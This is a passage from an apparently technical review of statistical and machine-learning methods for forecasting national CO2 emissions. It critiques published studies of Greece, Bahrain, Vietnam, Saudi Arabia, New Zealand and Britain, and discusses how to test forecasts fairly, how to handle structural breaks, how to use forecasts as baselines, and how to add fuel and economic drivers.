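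A simple comparison supports the 6% figure. On EDGAR's totals, as given in Worldometer's *Greece CO2 Emissions*, repeating the 2019 value would have missed the next five years by 16% on average, and a drift forecast based on data from 1970 onward would have missed by 20%. Tranoulidis instead argues that his model beats a no-change forecast because its Theil inequality coefficient is well below 1. But the version reported by his software, EViews, always lies between 0 and 1, so a low value isn't evidence that a model beats no-change. The no-change forecast itself would score about 0.08.

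The model might not have done as well in real time. Tranoulidis calls 2020–2024 a holdout period, which means the model shouldn't have been fitted to those years, but the only coefficients he reports were estimated from data that include them. If he used those coefficients for the test, the forecasts depended partly on the outcomes they were supposed to predict. The effect may be small, because the model has two coefficients estimated from 65 values, but 2020 was an unusual year and could have mattered.

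His tests also showed that the model's behaviour changed in the late 2000s, around the time emissions peaked. He kept a single model for the whole period because its errors passed the other standard checks, and because he wanted a benchmark for later studies instead of a model of the break. That choice is reasonable for a forecast made in the middle of a long decline, but the 6% error doesn't measure how accurate a forecast made at the peak would have been.

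Tranoulidis projects a further fall to 45.5 million tonnes in 2030, with a range from 20.0 to 71.2 million. Emissions were 52.5 million tonnes in 2024 and 71.0 million in 2014, according to EDGAR. The range therefore runs from a fall of more than 60% from the 2024 level to a return to the 2014 level. It reflects the uncertainty better than the narrow intervals that drift models often give, but a government checking its progress towards a 2030 target would learn little from it.

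### Bahrain, where the test included a peak

*Predicting the Evolution of CO2 Emissions in Bahrain with Automated Forecasting Methods* (2016) fitted seven methods to emissions per person from 1960 to 1993 and used them to forecast the 18 years from 1994 to 2011. Emissions per person rose to a peak of 29.8 tonnes in 1998, then fell to about 20 by 2001. Forecasters could not have foreseen this peak from the data available at the end of 1993.

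The most accurate method was a small univariate neural network, which uses only past emissions. Its RMSE was 35% lower than that of automatic exponential smoothing, 42% lower than that of a no-change forecast, 47% lower than that of ARIMA and 90% lower than that of Holt-Winters. Compared with the no-change forecast, the error was about 11% smaller for exponential smoothing, about 9% larger for ARIMA and nearly six times as large for Holt-Winters, which is plausible for a method that extends a slope for 18 years.

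The study found the network's advantage over exponential smoothing to be significant at the 1% level. But all 18 errors come from one forecast, and a forecast that is too high in 2005 will probably be too high in 2006 as well, so the errors are far from 18 independent pieces of evidence. The methods might have ranked differently with another forecast origin.

The study then used the network to forecast 2012–2021, starting from 19.34 tonnes per person. It predicted an end to the decline and a rise to 23.09 tonnes in 2020 and 23.17 in 2021. Two datasets now show what happened:

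| Emissions per person (t) | 2011 | 2020 | Change | Forecast error for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 19.34 | 23.09 | +19% | |
| World Bank series, as revised | 21.47 | 21.98 | +2% | 5% too high |
| Worldometer | 24.02 | 24.83 | +3% | 7% too low |

The revised World Bank figures come from Macrotrends' *Bahrain Carbon (CO2) Emissions 1960-2024* and the others from Worldometer's *Bahrain CO2 Emissions*, which also gives 25.19 tonnes for 2021. The forecast level was fairly accurate by either measure, and the decline did stop, but the predicted 19% increase didn't happen. The forecast was close to the revised series mainly because statisticians had raised the 2011 figure by 11%, more than half of the predicted rise. A forecast of no change from the revised 2011 figure would have missed 2020 by only 2%.

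Emissions per person also don't show how the national total changed. According to Macrotrends, Bahrain's total emissions rose 25% between 2011 and 2020, from 26.0 to 32.5 million tonnes, because the population grew quickly. Even with a good forecast of emissions per person, predicting the total well would require a good population forecast.

### Vietnam

Two recent studies of Vietnam disagree about the simple models. One of them, *Forecasting annual CO2 emissions in Vietnam using ARIMA; Holt-Winters exponential smoothing models* (2025), reports a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 18.65% for Holt-Winters and almost 26% for ARIMA. These errors measure how closely the models fit historical data, so they don't test forecasting, but they are large even for a fit. The ARIMA model differences the data three times, which makes its long-run forecast a curve. Hyndman's automatic software allows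 at most two differences. Both models predict that emissions will rise significantly over the next five years.

Nguyen (2026), in *Annual CO2 Emissions Forecasting in Vietnam Using a PCA-Stacked Bidirectional LSTM Model*, used a better test on data from 1990 to 2023. Each forecast used only data from earlier years, with one more year added each time. The main model, a neural network that also uses economic data, was more robust than simpler networks and other machine-learning methods, but Nguyen found that classical time-series models "remain highly competitive" in small samples. With only 34 annual values, a network has little data to learn from, while an ARIMA model may have only two or three coefficients to estimate.

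### What a fair test needs

Nguyen's procedure is called an expanding window, or rolling origin. Using several forecast origins matters because a single one can make almost any method look good or bad. The next table shows five-year forecasts from five origins, based on EDGAR's totals for Greece from Worldometer. The first method is drift from 1970, the second repeats the last value, and the third repeats the total change of the previous five years. Positive errors mean the forecast was too high.

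| Forecast origin | Year forecast | Drift from 1970 | No change | Last five years' change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2002 | −3% | −13% | −8% |
| 2002 | 2007 | +3% | −7% | +5% |
| 2007 | 2012 | +43% | +30% | +40% |
| 2012 | 2017 | +28% | +19% | −17% |
| 2017 | 2022 | +32% | +24% | +0.2% |

A researcher who tested only from 1997 or 2002 would recommend drift. One who tested only from 2017 would find continuing the recent change almost perfect, although the same method gave forecasts 40% too high from the 2007 peak. Even five origins are few, and forecasts from neighbouring origins share most of their data. Oyinlola and colleagues describe a rolling-origin procedure but publish only one set of scores per country. Results for each origin would show whether a low average came from steady accuracy or from one lucky period.

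The test must also use only information the forecaster would have had at each forecast origin. It cannot use later fuel use data, estimate coefficients from the test years, or choose a model by its score on those years. Ideally, it should also use the figures as published at the time, because later revisions can be as large as Bahrain's 11%.

Judging a model's error requires a no-change benchmark. An error of 5% would be poor for Taiwan after 2012, where a no-change forecast missed by about 2%, but very good for Greece after 2019, where it missed by 16%. Errors from other studies are no substitute. Hung and Abdullah compare their 1.4% error with results from Saudi Arabia, India, Pakistan, Türkiye and Canada, but these cover different periods and horizons, and the Canadian result comes from a study that forecast lynx data, not emissions.

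*What drives the European carbon market?* (2024) shows how to use the benchmark properly, though it forecasts the price of emission permits rather than emissions. It reports how each model compares with no-change at each horizon tested, from one to twelve months, and how often the model predicts the direction correctly. Adding drift helped slightly at the shortest horizons and made little difference from three months to a year. At twelve months, the drift forecast predicted the direction correctly less than half the time.

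Reporting errors separately for each horizon is especially important for emissions, because a wrong slope adds little error at first. In EDGAR's data for Taiwan, a drift forecast was slightly more accurate than a no-change forecast over the first five years after 2012, with an average error of 2.5% against 2.9%. Over the next five years, drift's average error was 14.9%, against 1.8% for no-change. The ten-year averages of 8.7% and 2.3% don't show that drift was a reasonable choice for a short forecast. Reporting the sign of the errors would also help, because MAE, MAPE and RMSE don't show whether a model tends to overpredict growth.

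The test years should also include turning points, since these cause the largest errors. Of the studies with a genuine forecasting test, only the one on Bahrain clearly has a peak between the forecast origin and the last test year. In that study, ARIMA and Holt-Winters were both less accurate than a no-change forecast. Taiwan's growth had ended before 2012, and the declines in Greece and the United States had begun more than ten years before their tests. Good scores for those two countries show that a model can usefully extend an established decline, but not that it can forecast accurately through a turning point.

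A single average error over all test years would mostly reflect how many peaks the period contained. A more informative test would report errors around turning points separately and measure how quickly each model adjusts afterwards. One country rarely has more than two or three major turning points in its record, so this test requires data from many countries. Even then, a world recession or a pandemic changes the direction of many national series in the same year, so forty countries whose emissions all dipped in 2009 provide much less evidence than forty independent turning points.

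## Improvements that still use only the emissions series

A forecaster who suspects that a country's emissions trend has changed can adjust the model without collecting other data. The usual options are to discard old years, let the slope adapt faster, or estimate when the trend changed and build that date into the model. Most of these reduce the error from extrapolating an outdated growth rate but make the forecast more sensitive to ordinary yearly noise.

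### Using fewer years

The simplest fix is to estimate the slope from recent years only. This removes old growth from the forecast but leaves fewer yearly changes to average, so random shocks move the slope more. Suppose the emissions index that rises by 5 points a year until 2010 and then falls by 3 a year is also affected by shocks of around 10 points a year. If a forecaster in 2020 averages the last m changes, the typical error from shocks is 10 ÷ √m. The last column combines this with the error from including growth before 2010, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares (all figures in points a year).

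| Yearly changes used | Error from old growth | Typical error from shocks | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 6.2 |

Ten changes do close to best here because the window starts exactly at the peak, but a real forecaster would have to guess when the peak was. Eleven would do very slightly better, because the extra change reduces the error from noise by more than the error it adds by including a year of the old growth. Even then, the slope error is about 3 points a year, or 30 points after ten years.

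Saudi Arabia shows how much the choice can matter. In *Baseline Forecasts of Carbon Dioxide Emissions for Saudi Arabia*, a study from the Saudi energy think tank KAPSARC, Gasim, Hunt and Mikayilov (2023) calculate that emissions grew by an average of 4.5% a year from 1975 to 2019 but fell by 1.6% a year after 2015. If emissions grew at the first rate from the 2019 total of 540 million tonnes, they would reach 3,239 million tonnes in 2060. At the second rate, which is based on only four yearly changes, they would fall to 279 million tonnes.

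The shortest window is a single year, so the forecast starts from the latest level and repeats the latest change. Econometricians call such forecasts "robust predictors" because they become accurate again soon after a break. They work well when emissions change smoothly. With shocks of 10 points a year, however, the latest change is so noisy that repeating it gives larger errors than the drift model even one year ahead, and the error is typically around 100 points after ten years.

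Intercept correction is a milder repair that keeps the model and shifts its forecasts by the latest error. A regression line through the whole index is 43 points too high in 2020, so the forecaster subtracts 43 from every later year, which lowers the 2030 forecast from 300 to 257. This corrects the level but leaves the slope at 3.7 points a year. It can also carry a temporary shock into every later forecast. Gasim and colleagues mention the method as a way to adjust short-term forecasts for 2020, when Saudi emissions from burning fuel fell by 3.3%. They end their data in 2019, partly because ending in such an abnormal year could distort the model's long-term forecasts.

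Damping, which shrinks the slope a little more for each year ahead, limits the error from a wrong slope. With a damping factor of 0.9, the drift forecast for 2030 drops from 250 to 238. If the decline continues to 190, that reduces the error from 60 points to 48. With the correct slope of −3, the same damping gives 202, which is 12 points too high. Damping is a simple safeguard when a forecaster does not know whether the trend will last, but it does not detect when the trend turns.

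### A subsidy that came and went

New Zealand's Clean Car Discount produced several trends in the emissions of new vehicles within a few years. The government paid rebates to buyers of low-emission cars from July 2021, charged fees on high-emission ones from April 2022, and ended both in December 2023. Dunker and Garg (2026), in *Introducing and Repealing an EV Subsidy*, divided the monthly average emissions of newly registered vehicles into three segments and extended the trend of each to the end of 2027.

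| Months used to fit the trend | Forecast for December 2024 (g CO2/km) | Forecast for December 2027 (g CO2/km) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015 – March 2022 | 169 | 156 |
| April 2022 – December 2023 | 119 | 80 |
| January – December 2024 | | 116 |

The actual figure for December 2024 was 151, so the first trend was 12% too high and the second 21% too low. The third trend is based on only twelve months of data. Buyers had brought purchases of electric cars forward to 2023 to get the rebate, and registrations recovered slowly during 2024. Part of the decline in average emissions in 2024 was therefore probably a recovery from that rush, but the forecast of 116 extends the whole decline for three more years.

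Dunker and Garg call these extrapolations mechanical and use them only to illustrate the differences between the segments. The figures also leave out older cars and the distance people drive, so they are not forecasts of national emissions.

A forecaster who knows the dates of the policy still doesn't know which trend to extend. Registrations of electric vehicles roughly tripled in New Zealand after the rebates began, but they did the same in the Australian state of Queensland, which had no rebate at first. When the rebates ended, New Zealand's registrations fell by about 72% relative to Queensland's, partly because buyers had rushed to register cars beforehand. Growth in the world supply of electric cars probably caused some of the decline in emissions under the policy, and that growth continued after the repeal, so returning to the trend from before the policy would also be wrong.

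### Testing for a break

A forecaster who chooses the window by eye can easily end up with the one that gives a welcome answer. A break test replaces that judgement with a rule. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, describe the most widely used procedure, which Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron published in 1998:

1. For every allowed date, fit one model to the years before it and another to the years after, and measure how much better the two fit than a single model.
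2. Take the largest improvement. As the best of many, it has to pass a higher threshold than a test of one date chosen in advance.
3. If it passes, test one break against two, then two against three, usually up to a maximum of five.

Each test for a break can give a false positive. Five tests at the 5% level could produce at least one up to 25% of the time, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% level for each test, although this makes a real break harder to confirm.

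The standard thresholds also assume that shocks are about equally large throughout the record, which is doubtful for a country that has been through a war or an economic collapse. Boldea and Hall recommend calculating the threshold from the data with the bootstrap. The forecaster fits a model without a break, multiplies each year's error by a random number such as +1 or −1, and adds the results back to the fitted values. This creates an artificial series with realistic shocks but no break. Running the test on 400 or 1,000 such series shows how large the best improvement tends to be when there is no break.

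For forecasting, the main drawback of a structural-break test is its minimum segment length, usually 15% of the sample. In a 55-year record, that is just over eight years, so the test cannot detect a peak until about eight years after it happens. Dunker and Garg set a minimum of ten months, so a forecaster using their setting could not have dated a break to December 2023 until late 2024.

### When a break passes for a unit root

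The procedure works on series without a unit root, or that the forecaster has differenced to remove one. But a break can make a series look as if it has a unit root, as Perron argued in 1989.

A unit-root test checks whether departures from a fixed trend line fade. Without random shocks, the index would consist of two straight lines. A single regression line through these 41 values is 15 points too high in 1980, 24 too low in 2010 and 43 too high in 2020. These departures last for years, and the test can't distinguish them from the effects of permanent shocks, so it tends not to reject the hypothesis of a unit root.

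Mistaking a break in the emissions trend for a unit root matters most after a recession, because forecasts from a unit-root model don't return to the new, falling trend. The model's prediction interval also widens without limit as the forecast horizon lengthens.

Allowing for breaks in the test is the obvious remedy, but it can cause the opposite error, rejecting a unit root too often. McKitrick, Strazicich and Lee (2010), in *Stationarity of Global Per Capita Carbon Dioxide Emissions*, explain that this happens with tests that allow a break in a series with a fixed trend but assume that a series with a unit root never has one. They used a test that allows breaks in both cases on emissions per person in 121 countries from 1950 to 2000. It rejected a unit root in 95 countries at the 10% level, compared with about 12 expected by chance if every series had one.

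In 2004, Markku Lanne and Matti Liski searched for breaks in long series of emissions per person from 16 industrialised countries. According to McKitrick and colleagues, Lanne and Liski found none they could readily link to the well-known oil price shocks. Yao and Zhao, by contrast, found turning points in 1980 in several countries' total emissions and attributed them to the oil crisis. The result therefore seems to depend on the method and on whether researchers study totals or emissions per person. A forecaster can model a break without knowing its cause, but then has little basis for judging whether the new trend will last.

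### Indicator saturation

The Bai–Perron test needs several years of data on each side of a break. Indicator saturation, which Yao and Zhao used, tests an indicator variable for every year and can find a break much closer to the forecast origin.

Castle and colleagues used a significance level of 0.01% in their work on atmospheric CO2 concentration. They tested more than 300 indicators, one for a single-year shock and one for a change of trend in nearly every year from 1862 to 2018, and could expect to keep about 0.03 of them by chance. Yao and Zhao, who used a 5% level, could expect to keep five or six per country by chance. At the stricter level, however, the method will often miss a modest change of trend until it has lasted for years.

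The equation kept nine single-year shocks and two changes of trend, in 1966 and 1997. Each trend indicator runs up to its date and is zero afterwards, so the forecast depends only on the trend that remains at the end of the data. Allowing for the two trend changes therefore lowered the forecast for 2100 from more than 680 parts per million to about 540.

The equations describe the yearly percentage growth of the concentration, and both imply growth of roughly 0.5% in 2018. By 2100, the growth rate rises to about 0.8% in the equation with one constant trend and falls to about 0.2% in the equation with the breaks. The data barely support a falling growth rate over a constant one, because the estimated trend after 1997 is smaller than its standard error. If growth stayed at the 2018 rate from the equation with the breaks, the concentration would reach about 600 parts per million by 2100.

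The dates of the breaks are also uncertain. When Castle and colleagues modelled the concentration together with temperature, ocean heat and sea level, the method dated the trend changes to 1991 and 2003, and the forecast for 2100 was almost 600. In both cases, saturation removed an outdated trend but couldn't determine the new one precisely enough to forecast 80 years ahead.

### Trends with a moving slope

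A structural time-series model doesn't need separate breaks, because it lets the slope change a little every year:

level this year = level last year + slope last year + level shock

slope this year = slope last year + slope shock

emissions this year = level this year + temporary shock

The forecaster estimates how large each kind of shock usually is. If the slope shocks are large, the slope follows recent data closely, and if they are zero, it never changes. The basic model's forecast is a straight line from the final level and slope, as in Holt's method. Its main advantage is a prediction interval that allows for further changes in slope.

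Gasim and colleagues applied both a structural model and indicator saturation to the logarithm of Saudi emissions from 1984 to 2019. They also allowed for sudden changes in the structural model. The table gives their forecasts in millions of tonnes.

| Method | 2030 | 95% interval | 2060 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural model | 632 | 538–743 | 948 | 300–2,997 |
| Indicator saturation | 671 | 506–890 | 941 | 631–1,403 |

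Gasim and colleagues see the similar forecasts as a sign of robustness, but the two models reach them in different ways. The saturation search kept only one indicator, for 1984, and missed the fall after 2015. Its equation pulls emissions towards a fixed long-run level, which the coefficients put at about 1,180 million tonnes, more than twice the 2019 total. The forecast rises because emissions close about 3% of the logarithmic gap to that level each year. The structural model includes a lower slope from 2015, which Gasim and colleagues link to economic reforms, but emissions still grow by about 1.4% a year in its forecast. By 2060 the saturation forecast is levelling off and the structural forecast is speeding up, and they happen to cross at about that time.

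The structural model's interval for 2060 is too wide to be of much use for planning, but it is more realistic than the other model's. The other model's interval is narrower because its equation doesn't allow the long-run level to change. If emissions kept declining as they did in 2015–2019, they would be 279 million tonnes in 2060, just below the wide interval and far below the narrow one.

### Long memory

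An ordinary ARIMA model uses a whole number of differences, so the effect of a shock either fades fairly quickly or is permanent. A long-memory model (ARFIMA) lets the number of differences, d, be a fraction. With d at 0.5, differencing subtracts half of last year's value, an eighth of the value two years ago, a sixteenth of the value three years ago and so on. If the model has no other terms, the effect of a shock of 100 shrinks to about 18 after ten years and 9 after 40.

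Belbute and Pereira (2022), in *ARFIMA Reference Forecasts for Worldwide CO2 Emissions and the National Dimension*, fitted ARFIMA models to emissions from 1950 to 2017 for six large emitters and the rest of the world. They estimated d to be between 0.19 and 0.44 and concluded that shocks fade slowly. A temporary policy would therefore have a long-lasting but not permanent effect.

The evidence against a unit root is weaker than Belbute and Pereira suggest. Each equation also has an ordinary autoregressive term, with a coefficient between 0.977 and 0.997, and all seven confidence intervals include 1. A coefficient of 1 is equivalent to a full difference and would make shocks permanent. Belbute and Pereira also found no significant breaks, even in Russia, where emissions collapsed in the 1990s. Unmodelled breaks can look like long memory for the same reason they can look like a unit root.

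The models' accuracy was checked only on the years used to fit them. The average error was 7.9% for China, whose emissions grew by about 7% a year over the period, so repeating the previous year's value might have been about as accurate.

For 2024, Belbute and Pereira forecast emissions of 2,756 million tonnes for India and 5,232 million for the United States. EDGAR's totals are 3,154 million and 4,632 million, so the forecasts were about 13% too low for India and 13% too high for the United States, though differences between the databases may explain a few percentage points of each error. For China, they forecast growth of about 2% between 2020 and 2024, while EDGAR's figures show about 10%. The totals for India and the United States were within the forecasts' 95% intervals, though India's was only just inside.

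### Neural networks and pretrained models

Neural networks can represent patterns that a linear model can't, such as growth that slows as it approaches a ceiling, but they need a lot of data to find them. One common type, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads a series in order and carries forward information from earlier values. Even an LSTM with only ten internal units has about 480 adjustable weights, while a national emissions record has around 50 annual values.

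Some comparisons on annual data favour flexible nonlinear models. Hung and Abdullah cite a study of Pakistan in which nonlinear methods had the lowest errors. Oyinlola and colleagues report that an LSTM did best on complex series, although they had only about 19 training values per country. With records this short, the test covers only a few years, and a researcher can adjust a flexible model's many settings until it does well. In Nguyen's stricter test on Vietnam, classical models were still competitive.

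Results are more consistent on daily data. Ajala, Adeoye and colleagues (2025), in *An examination of daily CO2 emissions prediction*, compared 14 univariate models on 638 daily totals for China, India, the United States, and the EU and Britain combined. R² ranged from 0.71 to 0.93 for the machine-learning models and from −0.06 to 0.72 for the ARIMA-type models. Li (2023), in *A comparative study of statistical and machine learning models*, found an LSTM was the best of six models on 1,004 daily values for China.

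These series have more than ten times as many values as an annual record, but the longer one covers less than three years. A network can learn from them that China's emissions peak in January and drop in February, but not how a national trend changes direction over a decade, because learning that depends more on the number of turning points in the data than on the number of values.

Pretrained models (also called time-series foundation models) might get around this shortage. Developers train one large network on many series from different fields, and users apply it to a new series without further fitting. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025) describes three leading families: Chronos, MOIRAI and TimesFM. The first Chronos models rescaled each series, rounded its values to a fixed set of levels and learned to predict the next level, much as a language model predicts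 the next word. In principle, such a model could learn from thousands of other series how long trends tend to last, which one country's record can't show.

It is unknown whether pretrained models help with annual emissions. The studies of Taiwan, Vietnam and the five countries trained their own networks rather than using pretrained ones, and work on pretrained models and carbon has concentrated on electricity. According to *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a project called CarbonX uses five pretrained models to forecast the carbon intensity of 214 power grids, normally up to 96 hours ahead. The newest Chronos model, Chronos-2, can read 8,192 past values, and an annual record would fill less than 1% of that. Its energy-related training data come from sources such as wind farms and smart meters, which record far more often than once a year.

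A fair test on annual totals would also take a long time. A pretrained model's training data may already include the outcomes it is tested on, and according to the 2026 paper, CarbonX's documentation doesn't address this overlap. Only data from after a model's release are sure to be absent from its training data. Chronos-2 came out in October 2025, so researchers can't finish a ten-year test on such data until the mid-2030s.

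### The forecast as a baseline

Some researchers, including Gasim and colleagues, defend univariate forecasts as projections of a future without new policy. On this view, a forecast hasn't failed if new policy reduces emissions below it. Gasim and colleagues average the forecasts from their two models to get 944 million tonnes for Saudi Arabia in 2060. They consider that outcome unlikely because the country has pledged net zero by then, and they use the figure to measure how much effort the pledge requires. They argue that a univariate model suits this purpose because it needs no assumptions about future economic growth or energy prices.

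Baselines of this kind can be used to turn a pledged cut into an emissions target. In 2021 Saudi Arabia promised to cut yearly greenhouse gas emissions by 278 million tonnes by 2030, relative to a baseline for which it gave no figures. Gasim and colleagues assume that CO2 makes up 80% of the cut and subtract that share from their average forecast of 651 million tonnes. This leaves a target of about 429 million tonnes, roughly a fifth below the 2019 level. But the target depends heavily on the baseline. If the ends of the saturation model's interval are used instead, it ranges from 284 million tonnes, about half the 2019 total, to 668 million, almost a quarter above it.

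The bigger difficulty is that a past trend doesn't represent current policy. Gasim and colleagues quote the IPCC's definition of a baseline, which includes measures that are already in force, legislated or planned. The emissions series contains the effects of such measures only in part:

- A one-off measure can have too much influence. Saudi Arabia raised energy prices in 2016 and 2018, which probably slowed emissions for a few years. A slope fitted to those years assumes, in effect, that similar price rises will continue.
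- A measure that hasn't taken effect has no influence. If a law passed in 2019 closes power stations in 2030, it belongs in the baseline, but data ending in 2019 contain no trace of it.

Belbute and Pereira's use of their forecasts has the same weakness. They define the policy effort a region needs as the gap between its forecast and a global target of cutting emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and 85% by 2050. The European Union needs less effort than most because its forecast is already falling, which they attribute to the inertia of the emissions system. But European climate policy contributed to the past decline, and emissions might stop falling if governments stopped tightening it. (Their efforts for 2050 also appear to use the forecasts for 2030. With the 2050 forecast, India's would be 168% of its 2010 emissions instead of 156%.)

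The gap between a baseline and the outcome also does not measure what policy achieved. In 2024, US emissions were about 600 million tonnes below Belbute and Pereira's forecast, and India's were about 400 million tonnes above theirs. Fuel prices, economic growth and model errors all contributed to those gaps. Defending a forecast as a baseline is reasonable if "baseline" means "the past trend, continued", but that is a weaker claim than "emissions under current policy".

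### Ruling out high scenarios

McKitrick and colleagues used past emissions to judge which long-term scenarios were plausible. They argued that world emissions per person are much steadier than total emissions. From 1980 to 2004, emissions per person averaged 1.15 tonnes of carbon (about 4.2 tonnes of CO2), with a standard deviation of 0.03 tonnes of carbon and no significant trend. Two standard deviations either side of the average gave a range of 1.09 to 1.21 tonnes of carbon.

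McKitrick and colleagues compared this range with 40 scenarios that the IPCC was using at the time. By 2050, 37 of the scenarios were outside it, and 23 were more than ten standard deviations above the average. The highest scenario required emissions per person to rise by almost 0.04 tonnes of carbon every year for 50 years, about twice the steepest trend since 1950. They concluded that emissions near the low end of the scenarios were the most likely.

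The range failed almost at once. Their draft is dated March 2010, and Belbute and Pereira's world total for that year, divided by a population of about 7 billion, is 1.3 tonnes of carbon per person, about five standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation measured only the yearly variation within one stable period, so it did not account for the possibility of another break like the one China's boom caused.

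Their broader conclusion has held up better. Emissions per person were still about 1.3 tonnes of carbon in 2025, far below the path of the highest scenario. Castle and colleagues note that many researchers now also consider the most extreme of the IPCC's later scenarios too high. The long record helped identify growth that would be unprecedented, but it didn't justify such a narrow range.

### Breaks that haven't happened yet

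A forecaster can model a past break once enough later data are available, but Castle and colleagues write that "little can be done" about unexpected changes after the forecast is made. At most, the forecaster can allow for the chance of such a change. If a country's trend changes at random, once every 20 years on average, the chance of at least one change is about 39% within ten years and 78% within 30.

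McKitrick and colleagues tried a method that estimates the size and timing of future breaks from past ones, but their world series contained only two breaks. The forecasts became implausibly unstable, and models with future breaks did worse in tests than models without them. That comparison may be misleading because the last break they found was in 1979. If the test years came after 1979, models without future breaks had an advantage that they would have lost in the 2000s.

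Just before a break, the latest data can even move in the opposite direction to the change that follows. New Zealand's government confirmed the end of the Clean Car Discount only a few weeks in advance, and buyers hurried to register low-emission cars while they could still get the rebate. The average emissions of newly registered vehicles fell to 93 grams per kilometre in December 2023, the lowest since at least 2015, then jumped to 168 in January. A model that adapted quickly would have forecast an even faster decline.

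## Forecasting emissions from economic and energy data

When a steelworks closes or a power company stops burning coal, the change shows up in production and fuel statistics as well as in emissions. A model that includes these outside variables, or drivers, can account for the cause of a change before the emissions trend turns. But drivers improve a forecast only if the forecaster knows their future values or can forecast them more accurately than emissions.

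### Regression, vector autoregression and cointegration

The simplest model of this kind is a regression on last year's emissions and one outside variable. With growth rates in % a year, it might look like this:

emissions growth(t) = −1 + 0.2 × emissions growth(t−1) + 0.8 × output growth(t) + error(t)

Suppose emissions grew by 1% last year. If industrial output grows by 3% this year, the model forecasts emissions growth of −1 + 0.2 + 2.4 = 1.6%. If a recession cuts output by 5%, it forecasts −4.8%. A univariate model would make the same forecast in both cases. However, the equation needs this year's output, which is not yet known. A forecaster can use last year's output instead, though it usually predicts this year's emissions less well.

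A vector autoregression (VAR) has one equation for each variable, and every equation uses past values of all the variables:

emissions growth(t) = a + b × emissions growth(t−1) + c × output growth(t−1) + error(t)

The equation for output growth has the same terms on the right with different coefficients. The forecaster calculates next year's values of both variables, uses them to calculate the following year's, and so on, so the model produces its own forecasts of the drivers. A VAR needs many coefficients. With five variables and two lags, each equation has 11, for a total of 55. At long horizons, forecasts from a VAR in growth rates normally return to average historical growth, as do those from an ARIMA model with one difference and a constant.

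Cointegration uses the levels of the variables, which growth rates leave out. Emissions and coal use may both have a unit root, so neither returns to a fixed trend. But they can't wander far apart in a country that gets most of its energy from coal, because burning coal is what produces the emissions. Two series are cointegrated if some combination of them keeps returning to a stable level, for example:

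gap(t) = emissions(t) − 2 × coal use(t) − constant

If emissions are 20 million tonnes above the level that coal use implies, and half of any gap closes each year, an error-correction model lowers next year's forecast by 10 million tonnes. Forecasters should test whether the gap does close, because any two series that grow for decades will look related. Even when it does, forecasting emissions ten years ahead still requires a forecast of coal use ten years ahead.

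### What the forecaster knows about the drivers

Researchers test these models in three ways, and the results aren't comparable:

| Test | Driver values used for the target year | What the error measures |
|---|---|---|
| Known drivers | Actual values, published later | Whether the relation with emissions still holds |
| Forecast drivers | Forecasts made at the forecast origin | How accurate a real forecast would have been |
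| Nowcast | Early data for a year whose emissions are still unreported | How well early data can stand in for the official total |

A test with known drivers produces a conditional forecast, such as what emissions would be if coal use fell by half. It doesn't predict whether coal use will fall that much. Only a test with forecast drivers gives a fair comparison with a univariate model at the same horizon. The neural network in the Taiwan study probably had low errors because its test was closer to one with known drivers.

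Nowcasting is useful because official emissions figures arrive late. *Nowcasting U.S. state-level CO2 emissions and energy consumption* (Fosten and Nandi, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which the US government publishes each state's CO2 emissions about two years and three months after the year ends. Figures for the state's total energy use come out after a year and a half, and figures for electricity sales after only two months.

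### Why fuel use nearly determines emissions

The EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, calculates emissions by multiplying energy use by a carbon factor, the amount of CO2 a fuel releases per unit of energy. *Econometrics for Modelling Climate Change* (Castle and Hendry, 2021) lists the agency's factors as 205.7 pounds of CO2 per million British thermal units (Btu) for bituminous coal, 161.3 for diesel and heating oil, and 117.0 for natural gas.

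Suppose an economy uses 1,000 million Btu of energy, with 400 million from coal, 300 million from oil and 300 million from gas:

400 × 205.7 + 300 × 161.3 + 300 × 117.0 = 165,770 pounds, or about 75 tonnes of CO2

A forecaster who knew next year's three fuel figures would have little left to forecast besides small changes in fuel quality and emissions from sources such as cement. Total energy use is less informative. If power companies replace half of the coal with gas, emissions fall by 11% even though total energy use stays the same. Something similar happened in the United States in 2019, when energy use fell by 0.9% and energy-related emissions fell by 2.8%, according to Enerdata's *US energy-related CO2 emissions decreased by 2.8% in 2019*.

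Fosten and Nandi estimated emissions growth in the 50 states and Washington, D.C., for 2009–2018, adding economic and energy data in the order in which they would have been published. They compared these estimates with a benchmark based on each state's average past growth. Personal income data barely improved on the benchmark. Monthly electricity sales reduced the error by 10–15% by the end of the year being estimated. The error dropped by almost 75% once the actual figure for total energy use was available.

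That last improvement comes 18 months after the year ends, which is still nine months before the official emissions figure. Fosten and Nandi considered estimating each fuel separately, as the EIA does, but decided against it because they would have had to predict every fuel in every sector, and the errors in those predictions could add up.

### Britain: coal, oil, capital and GDP

Castle and Hendry fitted their model of British emissions to data from 1861 to 2013 and reserved 2014–2017 for testing. Its drivers are coal use, oil use, GDP and the capital stock (buildings, machinery and other long-lived assets). They used indicator saturation to look for one-off shocks and lasting shifts in every year. At a significance level of 0.1%, their 307 candidate variables should produce only about 0.3 false positives. They kept nine indicators, then reduced these to three lasting shifts and a few temporary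 shocks.

| Last year before the shift | Change in emissions for given drivers (million tonnes) | Castle and Hendry's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1925 | −61 | A law creating the national electricity grid |
| 1969 | +62 | Conversion from coal gas to natural gas |
| 2010 | −70 | The 2008 Climate Change Act and a 2009 EU directive on renewable energy |

The long-run relation between the variables, leaving out the constant and the shifts, is:

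emissions = 2.0 × coal + 1.4 × oil + 1.25 × capital − 0.35 × GDP

The GDP coefficient is small compared with its standard error, so GDP adds little to the long-run relation once the other three variables are included. The coefficients come from a yearly equation in which 49% of last year's emissions carry over. In that equation, a tonne of coal adds 1.86 tonnes of CO2 in the year it is burned and subtracts 0.84 the year after. The total long-run effect is (1.86 − 0.84) ÷ (1 − 0.49) = 2.0 tonnes of CO2.

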